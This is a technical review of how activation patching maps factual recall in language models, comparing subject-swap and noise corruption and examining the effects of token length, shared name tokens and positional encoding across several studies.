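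The paper includes four sample pairs, with prompts 8 to 11 tokens long. The pairs match the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto, "Wii MotionPlus" with "Chromebook Pixel" (who developed it), Honus Wagner with Don Shula (which sport), and Schreckhorn with Afghanistan (which continent).

Subjects of equal length can still differ in type and popularity. In the Schreckhorn pair, one subject is a Swiss mountain that few people outside the Alps have heard of, and the other, Afghanistan, is a country that is often in the news. Zhang and Nanda don't match subjects on either property, so a patch between these two prompts carries both differences along with the change of continent.

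They report how confident three models are on the clean prompts:

| Model | Average probability of correct token | Average logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 large | 41.1% | 5.88 |
| GPT-2 XL | 49.0% | 6.85 |
| GPT-J | 50.1% | 7.36 |

Zhang and Nanda call the 49.0% figure accuracy in their main text, but their appendix gives it as an average probability. It is well above the 27.0% that GPT-2 XL averaged on Meng and colleagues' 1,000 prompts. The higher figure may come partly from better-known facts and partly from prompts that narrow down the answer more. Either way, the dataset favours facts for which the model gives the correct answer a relatively high probability. This helps in practice because a large gap in logit difference keeps the normalised patching effect stable.

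### Pairs built for other purposes

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses looser criteria for its CounterFact pairs. The two prompts in a pair must have the same relation but different subjects and answers. A list of permitted answers, with five options plus "unknown", follows both prompts and keeps the model's next token meaningful.

Listing the options in the prompt makes replies much easier to score, but it lets the model select the correct answer from the list instead of producing it from memory alone. The list makes no difference at the last subject token, which comes before it, but it might matter a great deal at the final position, where a patch could affect how the model chooses among the options.

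*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also selects its examples so that about half of the patches change the model's prediction at each token position and block of layers. This makes sense because the paper trains a second model to predict what a patch will do, and if most patches did nothing, that model could score well by always predicting no change. A study of where recall happens has to do all its filtering before the first patch, because it measures how often patches change the answer at each place, and selecting examples by that outcome would distort the measurement.

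Afendulev and colleagues face a similar matching problem with documents instead of subjects. To study why a model reports that an answer came from a document or from its own knowledge, they copy cached keys and values, the stored vectors that later tokens attend to, between runs in which the model answers the same question after reading different documents. For each fact, they wrote seven one-sentence documents with equal token counts under each model's tokenizer, so the question starts at the same position in every run and they can copy the cache without padding.

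They started with 155 facts over eight relations, ranging from 30 capitals and 26 chemical symbols to 12 painters, 12 composers and 12 inventors. The length requirement and the recall check then shrank this pool. The later tables give percentages of eligible facts, so readers cannot easily see how many facts support each result. Matching subjects would leave even fewer usable facts in the smaller relations. For example, if the 12 inventors had names of four different lengths, each length group would contain three inventors on average, before any test of answers or popularity.

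After the first checks, between 92% and 100% of their runs were eligible, meaning that they gave the expected answer and the expected report of its source. The rate depended on the model and the type of document. The exception was OLMo-3-7B with an irrelevant document, at 81% to 82%, mainly because it refused to answer. Attrition figures are most useful when broken down by model, relation and filter, because a single overall count would hide exceptions like this one.

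### New pairs for each model, fixed pairs for each study

Pairs that work for one model can fail for another at almost every step. A different tokenizer can split the two names into unequal numbers of tokens, or give the two answers the same first token. The models may also recall different facts. Afendulev and colleagues run their recall check separately for each of their four models and note that the resulting sets of facts may differ. Popularity is the only criterion that does not depend on the model, but it is a proxy for training data, which varies between models.

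GPT-2 large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J share a tokenizer, so pairs matched in token length for one model are matched for all three. This let Zhang and Nanda use PairedFacts on all of them. The models may not all recall the same facts, though, and GPT-2 large is noticeably less confident than GPT-2 XL on the same pairs. Rerunning the recall check for each model would take little effort and guard against this.

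The alternative is to choose inputs that suit every model at once. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how this is done in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a common test for methods that locate circuits and variables inside language models. MIB's version of the IOI task uses only people's names that are a single token in Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. This works for first names, but few landmark names would be a single token in all four models.

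MIB also applies its accuracy test to whole tasks, keeping a model-task pair if the model gets at least 75% of the examples right. This filters less than checking every fact, because the examples the model gets wrong stay in. It suits tasks like IOI, which even small models do well. But the set of prompts Llama-2-7b answers correctly is only about a quarter the size of CounterFact, so studies of factual recall generally need to filter individual facts.

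Rebuilding the pairs for each model makes comparisons between models harder, because a difference between their maps could come from the models or from the two sets of facts. One remedy is to report each model's results both on its own full set of pairs and on the pairs that pass every filter for both models. The shared set will be smaller and its facts better known, but any difference on it cannot come from the choice of facts.

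The pairing should stay fixed within a study. MIB assigns each input a fixed counterfactual (the second input, from which experimenters copy activations) and distributes these pairings with the data. If each research group chose its own second prompts, a new method could look better because its pairs were easier. Arad and colleagues describe a private test set for IOI with names that do not occur in the public data. Someone building subject swaps can similarly set aside some pairs until the analysis is final.

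Makelov and colleagues sampled pairs at random within each relation, which gives every pair an equal chance of selection, but others need the published sample to reproduce it. Afendulev and colleagues chose their false answers by a fixed rule, cycling through the other values of the same relation, so anyone with the same ordered list can reproduce the choice. For matched subjects, a useful release would contain both prompts and their answers, token counts, the exact model and tokenizer versions, and the popularity figures with their date. It would also include the rejected candidates so that others could try a different matching tolerance.

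If a fixed list of pairs contains an odd one, every study that uses the list will include it. Publishing two or three alternative pairings of the same subjects would let researchers measure how much the choice of partner affects the results, and the extra runs would take little compute.

### Subjects without a partner of the same length

Some subjects will have no partner with the same token count, even in a long list. The usual response is to drop them, which is the cleanest option when the pool is large because every remaining pair is fully aligned. However, this narrows the set of facts and skews the sample toward famous subjects, because tokenizers tend to split rare names into more tokens and long names are harder to match.

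Dropping can also exclude a whole kind of case. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models recover from deleted words, replaced words, misspellings and inserted sentences. Patching needs aligned tokens, so in their pretrained models they patched only the replacements and misspellings. Deletion and replacement reduced accuracy the most, so the patching results leave out one of the two most harmful kinds of corruption. A subject-swap study that drops every long name has a similar gap, though it is harder to see.

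Padding lengthens the shorter prompt so that the experimenter can keep its subject. An experimenter could write "the old" before one landmark and only "the" before the other, but the extra word may affect the model's answer. Special padding tokens, hidden from attention, avoid this problem. If they go in front of the shorter prompt, the ends of the two prompts line up in the computer's memory. Whether the matching tokens also have the same position numbers depends on how the software assigns them, so the experimenter has to check. In PairedFacts, the "The" before "Eiffel Tower" acts as padding, but even when two prompts have the same number of tokens, an article in one can line up with part of a name in the other.

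Aligning by span means matching corresponding parts of the prompts instead of absolute positions. The last token of one name is matched with the last token of the other, and each word of the template with the same word in the other prompt. Makelov and colleagues patch between facts this way, whatever the lengths of the two names. When the lengths differ, some tokens in the longer name have no counterpart, so the experimenter can't copy the whole name position by position. This also rules out checking that such a copy at the input turns the swapped prompt into the clean one. The copied activation may also come from a different position in the sentence, in which case the patch carries that difference too.

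Noise corruption needs no partner subject, because it alters the embeddings of the original name and leaves the prompt length unchanged. Zhang and Nanda recommend subject swaps whenever possible and treat noise as a fallback when the tokens cannot be aligned or no similar subject exists. The noised embeddings are unlike anything in the model's training, and the corrupted prompt has no correct answer. To calculate a logit difference with noise, Zhang and Nanda use the other answer from the matched pair. A subject without a partner would need a substitute for that answer, such as another answer from the same relation.

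For most studies, it makes sense to look for more candidates first and then drop any subjects that remain unmatched. Span alignment is a reasonable choice when the experiment concerns only the last subject token and dropping unmatched subjects would leave too few pairs. Noise runs test something slightly different, so they belong in a separate analysis. Averaging them with swap runs would make it impossible to tell which method produced a peak.

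## Experiments that compare subject swaps with random noise

Random noise and a subject swap both stop the model from answering "Paris", but only the swap gives it another fact to recall. Zhang and Nanda ran both methods on the same facts and got noticeably different maps of factual recall, so experimenters shouldn't choose between them on convenience alone.

### The peak in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda used their PairedFacts prompts for both the subject-swap and noise runs, with the same kind of noise as Meng and colleagues. In both kinds of run, they restored the clean MLP activations at the last subject token in a window of five adjacent layers, and moved this window through the model.

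The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, close to the peak in the 2022 experiments, but that peak hardly stood out with swaps. This was true for both probability and logit difference. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the swap peak. GPT-2 large showed a similar disparity. Patching the first three layers also had large effects, but Zhang and Nanda set these effects aside because GPT-2's first MLP block strongly influences the output on any task.

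Some difference in probability is to be expected, because a swap gives "Paris" a strong rival. Suppose, as an invented example, that the logit difference is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the swapped run, and that noise brings it to 0. A patch then closes a quarter of the gap in each case. The probabilities treat "Paris" and "Rome" as the only candidates:

| Second run | LD before patch | LD after patch | Normalised patching effect | Rise in P(Paris) |
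| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped | −6 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Noised | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.318 |

The patch scores equally well in both runs on the normalised measure, but it raises the probability seven times as much in the run with noise. This can't fully explain Zhang and Nanda's result, because their peaks also differed in normalised logit difference.

Another possible reason is that a swap preserves whatever the two subjects have in common, such as being a landmark in a large city. Noise removes this shared information too, and later layers may need it to find the right answer. Restoring the MLP outputs would then have a larger effect after noise because more information is missing for them to supply. If so, the noise peak is real, but part of it reflects work the model does for any landmark. Zhang and Nanda instead suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing.

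### How the metric changes the last subject token

Zhang and Nanda also restored MLP outputs at every token position, again in windows of five layers. They added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

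In the swap runs, the last subject token appears to matter far more than the middle ones when measured by probability. Measured by logit difference, its lead is small, and with noise the middle tokens have the larger total effect.

The S-shaped relationship between logits and probability can produce this pattern. In the invented example, the swapped run starts at a logit difference of −6. A patch at the last subject token that adds 4 to the logit difference raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.117. A patch at a middle token that adds 1 raises it by 0.004. The first patch's effect is 4 times as large as the second's in logits, but about 28 times as large in probability.

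Both ratios are higher with swaps than with noise. So although swaps flatten the peak in the middle layers, they don't weaken the evidence that the last subject token matters more than the middle subject tokens. The totals include the first few layers, where MLP effects are large whatever the task, so they are weak evidence about the middle layers specifically. Zhang and Nanda found that the metric had the same influence with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

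### Why windows of layers sharpen the peak

Zhang and Nanda found a weak peak or none in the middle layers when they patched one MLP layer at a time, whichever corruption and metric they used. The prominent peak under noise therefore depends partly on restoring several layers together.

The effect of several layers can be measured by restoring them together in a single run (joint patching), or by restoring each in a separate run and adding up the effects. For a window of five layers centred on layer 4, both methods cover layers 2 to 6. The two results would agree if the layers contributed independently. With random noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the 2022 experiments, the peak effect from joint patching was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. For the other combinations of window, metric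 and corruption, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher.

They suggest two reasons. First, if an experimenter restores only layer 15, the MLP block in layer 16 still reads a largely corrupted residual stream and adds its own corrupted output. Restoring both layers prevents this. Second, several layers may together carry out a step that none can complete alone.

When the metric is probability, it can add to the effect because it is an S-shaped function of the logit difference. Suppose the logit difference starts at −6 and each of five patches adds 1 to it. The increases in the probability of "Paris" from applying each patch separately sum to about 0.02, while applying all five together brings the logit difference to −1 and raises the probability by 0.27.

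Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

The pattern in the original map is also less consistent than it looks, even with noise and wide windows. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reran the 2022 tracing experiment with its suggested settings. The average map again separated MLP effects from attention effects, but it also showed a weaker MLP effect at the end of the prompt. For many individual facts, the separation did not appear at all.

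### Whether noise takes the model outside its normal inputs

Noised embeddings match no real token, so the components that read them may behave in ways they never would on text. A patch could then score highly by repairing damage that has little to do with the missing fact, or score poorly because damage elsewhere stops later components from using the restored activation.

Zhang and Nanda present evidence for this from GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. In this task, the model completes a sentence with a name; "Mary" is the right answer, and the second "John" is the clue. They corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", and examined attention heads whose roles earlier work had described.

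Name mover heads attend to a name from the final position and copy it into the output. Across 500 clean prompts, they gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, the pattern was the same but with the two names' roles reversed, as expected. With random noise instead of a swap, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other.

Another group, the S-inhibition heads, largely determines what the name movers do. Restoring their clean values brought back the full logit difference after a swap (normalised patching effect of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The restored heads were the same in both cases, so something else in the noised run was still interfering with the name movers.

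The noise experiment also wrongly scored a first-layer head that detects repeated names as harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps with the task. The head reads the noised embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. The swap experiment did not produce this error.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and all of it comes from name completion. Factual recall may involve different components, and noise on a whole landmark name may be more or less disruptive than noise on one first name. A similar check on factual recall would compare attention in clean, swapped and noised runs for the heads that carry the answer from the subject to the final position.

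In the same task, the choice of word to corrupt can matter as much as the method of corruption. Corrupting the second "John" had revealed at most one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda left that word alone and corrupted the two names in the first sentence, they found all three with five of the six combinations of method and metric.

### Arithmetic, where swaps gave the sharper peak

Zhang and Nanda's arithmetic experiment suggests that noise doesn't exaggerate peaks consistently, which makes its effect hard to correct for. They gave GPT-J two solved arithmetic problems followed by an unsolved one, and corrupted the two numbers in the last problem either with noise or by swapping in other random numbers. Then they patched single MLP layers at the final token. For addition and subtraction, swaps gave results up to four times as concentrated as those from noise. For multiplication,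 the two methods nearly agreed.

This experiment differs from the factual one in the task, the patched position and the use of single layers, so we can't tell from it which of these reversed the result. It does show that noise doesn't always give the higher peak. Zhang and Nanda say they don't claim that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated.

The swap peak in arithmetic looked far more dramatic on a metric from an earlier study, which includes this term:

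(P_patched(answer) − P_swapped(answer)) / P_swapped(answer)

After a swap, the original answer usually has a tiny probability, so dividing by that probability magnifies any change. A rise from 0.001 to 0.02 gives a score of 19, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 gives only 2. Dividing by the gap between the clean and swapped runs avoids this problem.

### The case for noise

The main argument for noise is that it needs no matched second prompt. Meng and colleagues could therefore average across 1,000 facts, compared with the 145 pairs in PairedFacts.

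Noise can also suit questions about everything the subject contributes, including what it shares with similar subjects. If the experimenter has to measure effects by probability, noise leaves the correct answer's probability more room to fall. In the name-completion task, the correct name kept an average probability of 0.13 after noise but only 0.03 after a swap, which was too low for a further drop to reveal one of the heads that lower it.

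With random noise, the experimenter has to choose how much to add. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation barely affected the answers, so patching had too little damage to repair. They used three standard deviations instead, and set the level separately for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They also repeated each run with ten random draws, since some draws may disrupt the answers more than others.

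*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports that the effect at the last subject token persisted when the noise was drawn from a uniform distribution, when it matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and when the token after the subject was also corrupted. Maps of the effect were similar in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters. None of these tests replaced the subject with another real one, so they don't show whether the effect would survive a subject swap.

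### Swaps in a newer transformer

Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the same swap experiment on the transformer Pythia-2.8b for comparison with Mamba. They drew facts from six relations and paired each fact with a random one that had the same relation but a different answer. Restoring MLP outputs in windows of ten layers had an effect at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers, much as in the 2022 map.

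This is compatible with Zhang and Nanda's finding that swaps produce a much weaker peak in GPT-2 XL. Sen Sharma and colleagues used wide windows and measured probability, and both choices tend to make the last subject token stand out. They report that restoring a single layer in Pythia produced almost no visible pattern. They had no noise condition, so we can't tell from their experiment whether noise would have produced a higher peak on the same facts.

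A direct test on a current model would apply both corruptions to the same prompt pairs and report results for single layers as well as windows of layers. The largest model in Zhang and Nanda's experiments is GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many newer tracing studies still use noise. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) uses it to trace facts such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". Several papers from 2026 apply it to types of models that were uncommon or nonexistent when the method appeared.

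In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces the single MLP block with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether the effect of restoring a whole block comes from one expert or from the selected group. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. For each model, they used 128 CounterFact cases to choose a layer and an expert, then tested the choice on another 128. They patched only the final position.

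In Qwen3, restoring the output of the selected layer, layer 44, raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average. Restoring only the contribution of expert 69 raised it by 0.46, which was 0.40 more than the average for other active experts in the layer. In Mixtral, where layer 19 was selected, restoring the chosen expert worked less well than restoring the other active one. Restoring both selected experts together worked better on average than restoring other pairs.

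They also varied the strength of the noise while keeping the Qwen3 expert fixed. The last column below divides the third by the second:

| Noise (standard deviations) | Average fall in LD from noise | Average LD restored by expert 69 | Share restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 8.0% |

The raw effect grows almost fivefold, but the share of the gap that the expert restores stays close to 8%. This suggests that the strength of the noise matters little, but the result still depends on using noise. Lu and colleagues also used only one random draw per case.

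A subject swap would test whether expert 69 helps to distinguish one answer from another within a relation. Lu and colleagues found that patching in the expert's contribution from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), which partly answers the question, but a randomly chosen fact will usually differ in its relation too. Copying the expert's contribution from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into "The Colosseum is in the city of" would keep the relation fixed and show whether it moves the model from "Rome" towards "Paris".

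Swaps would also help show whether noise causes unusual routing in Mixtral. In 70 of the 128 Mixtral test cases, noise changed which two experts the router selected, and in nine of those it replaced both. It's unclear how often two real subjects would lead to such different selections. If they rarely do, some of what the Mixtral patches repair is unusual routing caused by the noise.

### Masked diffusion models

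Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, and each position can attend to the words on both sides of it. The last subject token is therefore no longer the first position with access to the whole name, which removes one reason to expect recall there. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with the autoregressive models LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They added noise, patched ten-layer windows and measured the share of the lost probability that each patch restored.

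Park and Jo found that the contribution of MLP outputs peaked at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers of all four models. In Qwen and Dream, which its developers initialised from Qwen's weights, early attention blocks also contributed, but less than the MLP blocks. This partly agrees with Choe and colleagues' finding that early attention matters in Qwen-based models.

Park and Jo also checked the location with two methods that don't use noise. They estimated each MLP output's influence on the answer from gradients, which requires no corrupted prompt, and they removed MLP outputs by setting them to zero. Both methods pointed to roughly the same place in the diffusion models. Setting ten layers' outputs to zero is also unnatural, but the gradient method avoids that problem.

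Park and Jo's second claim, that recall is more spread out in the diffusion models, is more open to doubt. They base it on the lower peaks in those models. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the models were less confident, by comparing facts with similar clean probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still only 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's.

Noise could lower the diffusion models' peaks even if their recall were as concentrated as that of ordinary models. In an ordinary left-to-right model, noise on the subject cannot affect the words before it. In a diffusion model, the noise can spread to every position, so restoring one position may leave more damage elsewhere. A swap also spreads in both directions, but it spreads coherent information about another subject. If the diffusion models' peaks were still lower with swaps, the case for more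 distributed recall would be much stronger.

### Speech

In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) traced facts in SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that accepts both text and speech. They converted the prompts that Meng and colleagues had gathered for GPT-2 XL into synthetic speech, located the subject in each recording, and added noise to the corresponding speech tokens. With text input, the tracing results closely resembled those for Llama 2. With speech input, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse, though still visible around the subject. Modica and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on speech only partly connects speech input to the text model's recall mechanisms.

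They measure the change in the answer's probability but don't divide it by the gap between the clean and noised runs. If SpiritLM assigns its answers lower probability when the question is spoken, all the effects will be smaller even if recall works the same way. Dividing by the gap would address this. A subject swap would then test whether the remaining weakness is specific to noise, by checking whether activations from a spoken "Eiffel Tower" can turn the answer to a spoken "Colosseum" prompt into "Paris".

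Finding a matching name to swap in is harder in speech than in text, because two names with the same number of text tokens may take different amounts of time to say. But the recordings are synthetic, so an experimenter could easily generate recordings of many names and keep the pairs with equal numbers of speech tokens.

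## Token length, position and shared parts of names

Patching works position by position, so one extra token in either name misaligns everything after it. Suppose that each word below is a single token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean prompt | Brooklyn | Bridge | is | in | the | city | of | |
| Swapped prompt | Golden | Gate | Bridge | is | in | the | city | of |

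Patching position 3 replaces the activation for "Bridge" with the one for "is", and patching position 7 replaces the activation for "city" with the one for "of". The model predicts the answer from the eighth position of the longer prompt, but the clean run has no activation there to copy. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) nevertheless keeps pairs of unequal length and estimates the matching positions by interpolation.

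Giving both names the same number of tokens solves the alignment problem, but pairs of equal length can still produce very different maps. The model has to combine the tokens of a name, and patching picks up different parts of that process depending on which tokens differ. If each word is again one token, "Brooklyn Bridge" and "Tower Bridge" differ only in the first token, "Mount Etna" and "Mount Fuji" only in the last, and "Eiffel Tower" and "Brooklyn Bridge" in both.

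### Detokenization

Researchers call this joining of pieces detokenization. The pieces often mean little by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Names made of ordinary words also have this problem. For example, neither "Neil" nor "Young" identifies the singer Neil Young by itself.

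The same paper found that, in the early layers, the activation at the last token of a name or a split word rapidly loses information about which token it is and which tokens came before it. This suggests that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole, although the loss alone doesn't show what replaced the lost information.

### Single-token subjects

If combining a name's tokens affects where recall appears in the model, recall should appear in different places for single-token names. Choe and colleagues ran this experiment because they had found unusually strong effects in the early attention blocks of Qwen-based models and suspected that multi-token subjects were responsible. They rebuilt CounterFact with single-token subjects, paraphrasing the prompts so that all their models gave the same predictions, and ended up with 100 sentences. They tested GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2-1B,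 Qwen-2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and corrupted the subject with random noise instead of swapping it.

The early attention effect in the two Qwen-based models remained. When the subject is a single token, the effect can't come from joining the pieces of a name, because all earlier tokens are identical in the two runs and the subject is the only differing token that attention can read.

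In all four models, however, the effect increased at the token immediately after the subject, which is the first token of the relation. Choe and colleagues suggest that this token compensates for the short name. In a longer name, knowledge may accumulate across the tokens and come together at the last one. A single-token name leaves too little room for this, so the model may draw on knowledge at the next token instead.

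There are other plausible explanations. Information about the subject spreads to the relation tokens anyway. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), blocking attention from the earlier relation tokens to the subject lowered the correct answer's rank in the relation tokens' contribution to the output. Also, "Paris" alone doesn't show whether the name is complete or will continue with "Hilton", so the model might do some of the processing at the next token.

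The comparison is also confounded, because the single-token prompts use different facts and wording from those in the main experiment, and single-token names tend to be common. A cleaner test would put one-token and two-token subjects of similar popularity into the same template, and use swaps as well as noise.

### Pairs that share the first or the last token

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) give the most detailed account of how shared tokens affect patching. They artificially split English words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They then used the intact word as a reference for what the model should arrive at.

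Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last piece of the split word and the activation of the intact word, both taken in the next-to-last layer. It tracks the model's behaviour fairly well. In Llama 2 7B, the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity led to the same top next-token prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

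They then built pairs of split words that share exactly one token. One word in each pair has high canonicity and the other has low canonicity:

| Shared token | Split that works | Split that fails | Number of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 6,254 |

The experiment copies one activation at the second token from the successful run into the failed run. It then measures how far the patched activation in the next-to-last layer has moved towards the successful word ("poor" or "folder"), as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs. Busigin and Pinter count layers from 0, so their layer 1 is the model's second layer.

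| Shared token | Layer 1 attention output | MLP output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 53% | 28% at most, in layer 2 |
| First | 1% | 53%, in layer 1 |

When two-token names share their last token, the two runs are identical at the second position until attention brings in information from the first. Patching the second position before layer 1 therefore has no effect. Patching the layer 1 attention output there closes more of the gap between the runs than patching any other single component.

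When the first token is shared, attention reads the same "fo" in both runs and writes nearly the same vector at the second position. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens, so copying one over the other changes almost nothing. Attention still helps process these words, but the comparison hides its contribution because it is nearly the same in both runs, just as a subject swap hides the processing of the relation. The MLP block reads the second token, which does differ, so the measured effect appears there instead.

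Busigin and Pinter combine the two results into a two-stage description. Attention sends a signal about the first token to the last position, and the MLP block then combines it with the token already there. Most of the attention signal comes from three heads, which together close 39% of the gap.

The patches also change what the model predicts next. In pairs with a shared last token, the attention patch raised agreement with the intact word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%. Copying the same activation from an unrelated word gave 3.9%.

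Studies of factual recall disagree about whether attention or MLP blocks matter more in the early layers. For the same model and layer, a researcher who used only pairs with a shared last token would conclude from this experiment that attention matters more, while one who used only pairs with a shared first token would conclude that the MLP blocks do.

### Longer words and the place of the difference

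Busigin and Pinter next split words into up to six tokens, in pairs where only the first token differs, such as "ant + ic + ipa + tion" and "part + ic + ipa + tion". They copied the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which the copy closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B that was layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words, so most of the increase came with the third token.

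The depth also depends on which token differs. In 4,609 pairs of three-token words that differ only in the middle token, the curve reached 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5. The difference starts one position closer to the end, so it reaches the end at an earlier layer.

Each intermediate token helps pass on information about the first token within a window of two or three layers, and this window shifts about one layer deeper with each position. Replacing the activations at all the intermediate tokens with those from the failed run lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words, even though these tokens were the same in both runs. Patching at a token that two names share can therefore have an effect if an earlier token differs.

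### Positional encoding

The number of layers varies a great deal between models. Across twelve models, the best predictor Busigin and Pinter found is the positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the vectors that attention compares, so the match depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi reduces attention to tokens in proportion to their distance.

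Here is the first layer that closes 80% of the gap, for six of the models:

| Model | Encoding | Layers in model | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-2 large | Learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

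Twelve models is a small sample, but none of size, depth, tokenizer or training data separates the fast models from the slow ones. For instance, GPT-J and GPT-Neo 1.3B have the same tokenizer and training data, but GPT-J needs one layer for two-token words, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, needs five. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that relative encodings let an attention head find the preceding token in a single step, while models with learned positions first have to identify which token that is.

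The peaks that Meng and colleagues found at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, in layers 15 and 17, are at depths where the model is still joining the pieces of three-token and four-token words. Some of the effect in these early maps of factual recall may therefore come from assembling the name, with recall of facts about it happening at the same time or later. GPT-J would be a useful check because it finishes joining words much earlier. If assembly contributes to the peak, its contribution should move to the first few layers in GPT-J.

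Meng and colleagues found a hint of this when they noticed that early attention at the last subject token mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. They suggested that attention may store some of the facts, or that models with fewer layers may have to read the whole name in one or two layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) interpreted the effect in GPT-J as "recognizing and chunking the n-gram subject name", which is essentially detokenization. Busigin and Pinter's results fit that interpretation but suggest that the encoding explains the difference between models, since depth doesn't distinguish their fast models from their slow ones.

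*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* also froze the attention outputs at the last subject token in their corrupted state and found that this barely changed the effects of restoring other states there. It concluded that attention at that position is not an important mediator of recall. Choe and colleagues argue that this kind of test understates attention, because information can take another route when one is blocked. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the most important attention layer in this way reduced the effect by only 8%, but completely blocking early attention outputs strongly affected what the model could retrieve about the subject.

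### Are names like split words?

Busigin and Pinter studied common English words that were split artificially. They say their method can't cover proper names that the tokenizer always splits, because there is no intact version to compare with. Applying their results to landmarks is therefore an inference and calls for caution.

A model rarely sees "poor" split into "po" and "or" in training, but it may have seen a landmark's usual tokens thousands of times, so it could have a faster way of recognising them. Each pair of split words also contains one split that works and one that fails, so a patch partly repairs a failure. In a good subject swap, the model recognises both names.

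Third, many names consist of whole words. As a control, Busigin and Pinter patched ordinary two-word sequences with the same last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Patching the layer 1 attention output closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same metric. "Brooklyn Bridge" has two whole words, like "the cat", but names one thing, like "poor". The result for such names would probably fall between these two figures, but nobody has measured it.

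Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on actual names in *What's in a Name?*. Drug names have a stem and an ending, and the ending usually indicates the class of drug, as "-cillin" does in "ampicillin". The team replaced stems and endings with invented ones of similar length and patched between the resulting names in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 168 cases with 56 real endings.

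One comparison keeps an invented stem and changes the ending from real to invented, as in "dimicillin" and "dimiglimto". Copying activations from the name with the real ending had strong effects at the last subject token, roughly in layers 2 to 10, and at the final token of the prompt in later layers. The other comparison keeps an invented ending and changes the stem. Copying activations from the name with the real stem had much weaker effects.

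The first comparison resembles a pair with a shared first token, and the second resembles a pair with a shared last token. The results therefore show that the map depends heavily on which part of the name differs. They don't show that position is the reason, because the ending is both the last part of the name and the part that best predicts the drug's class.

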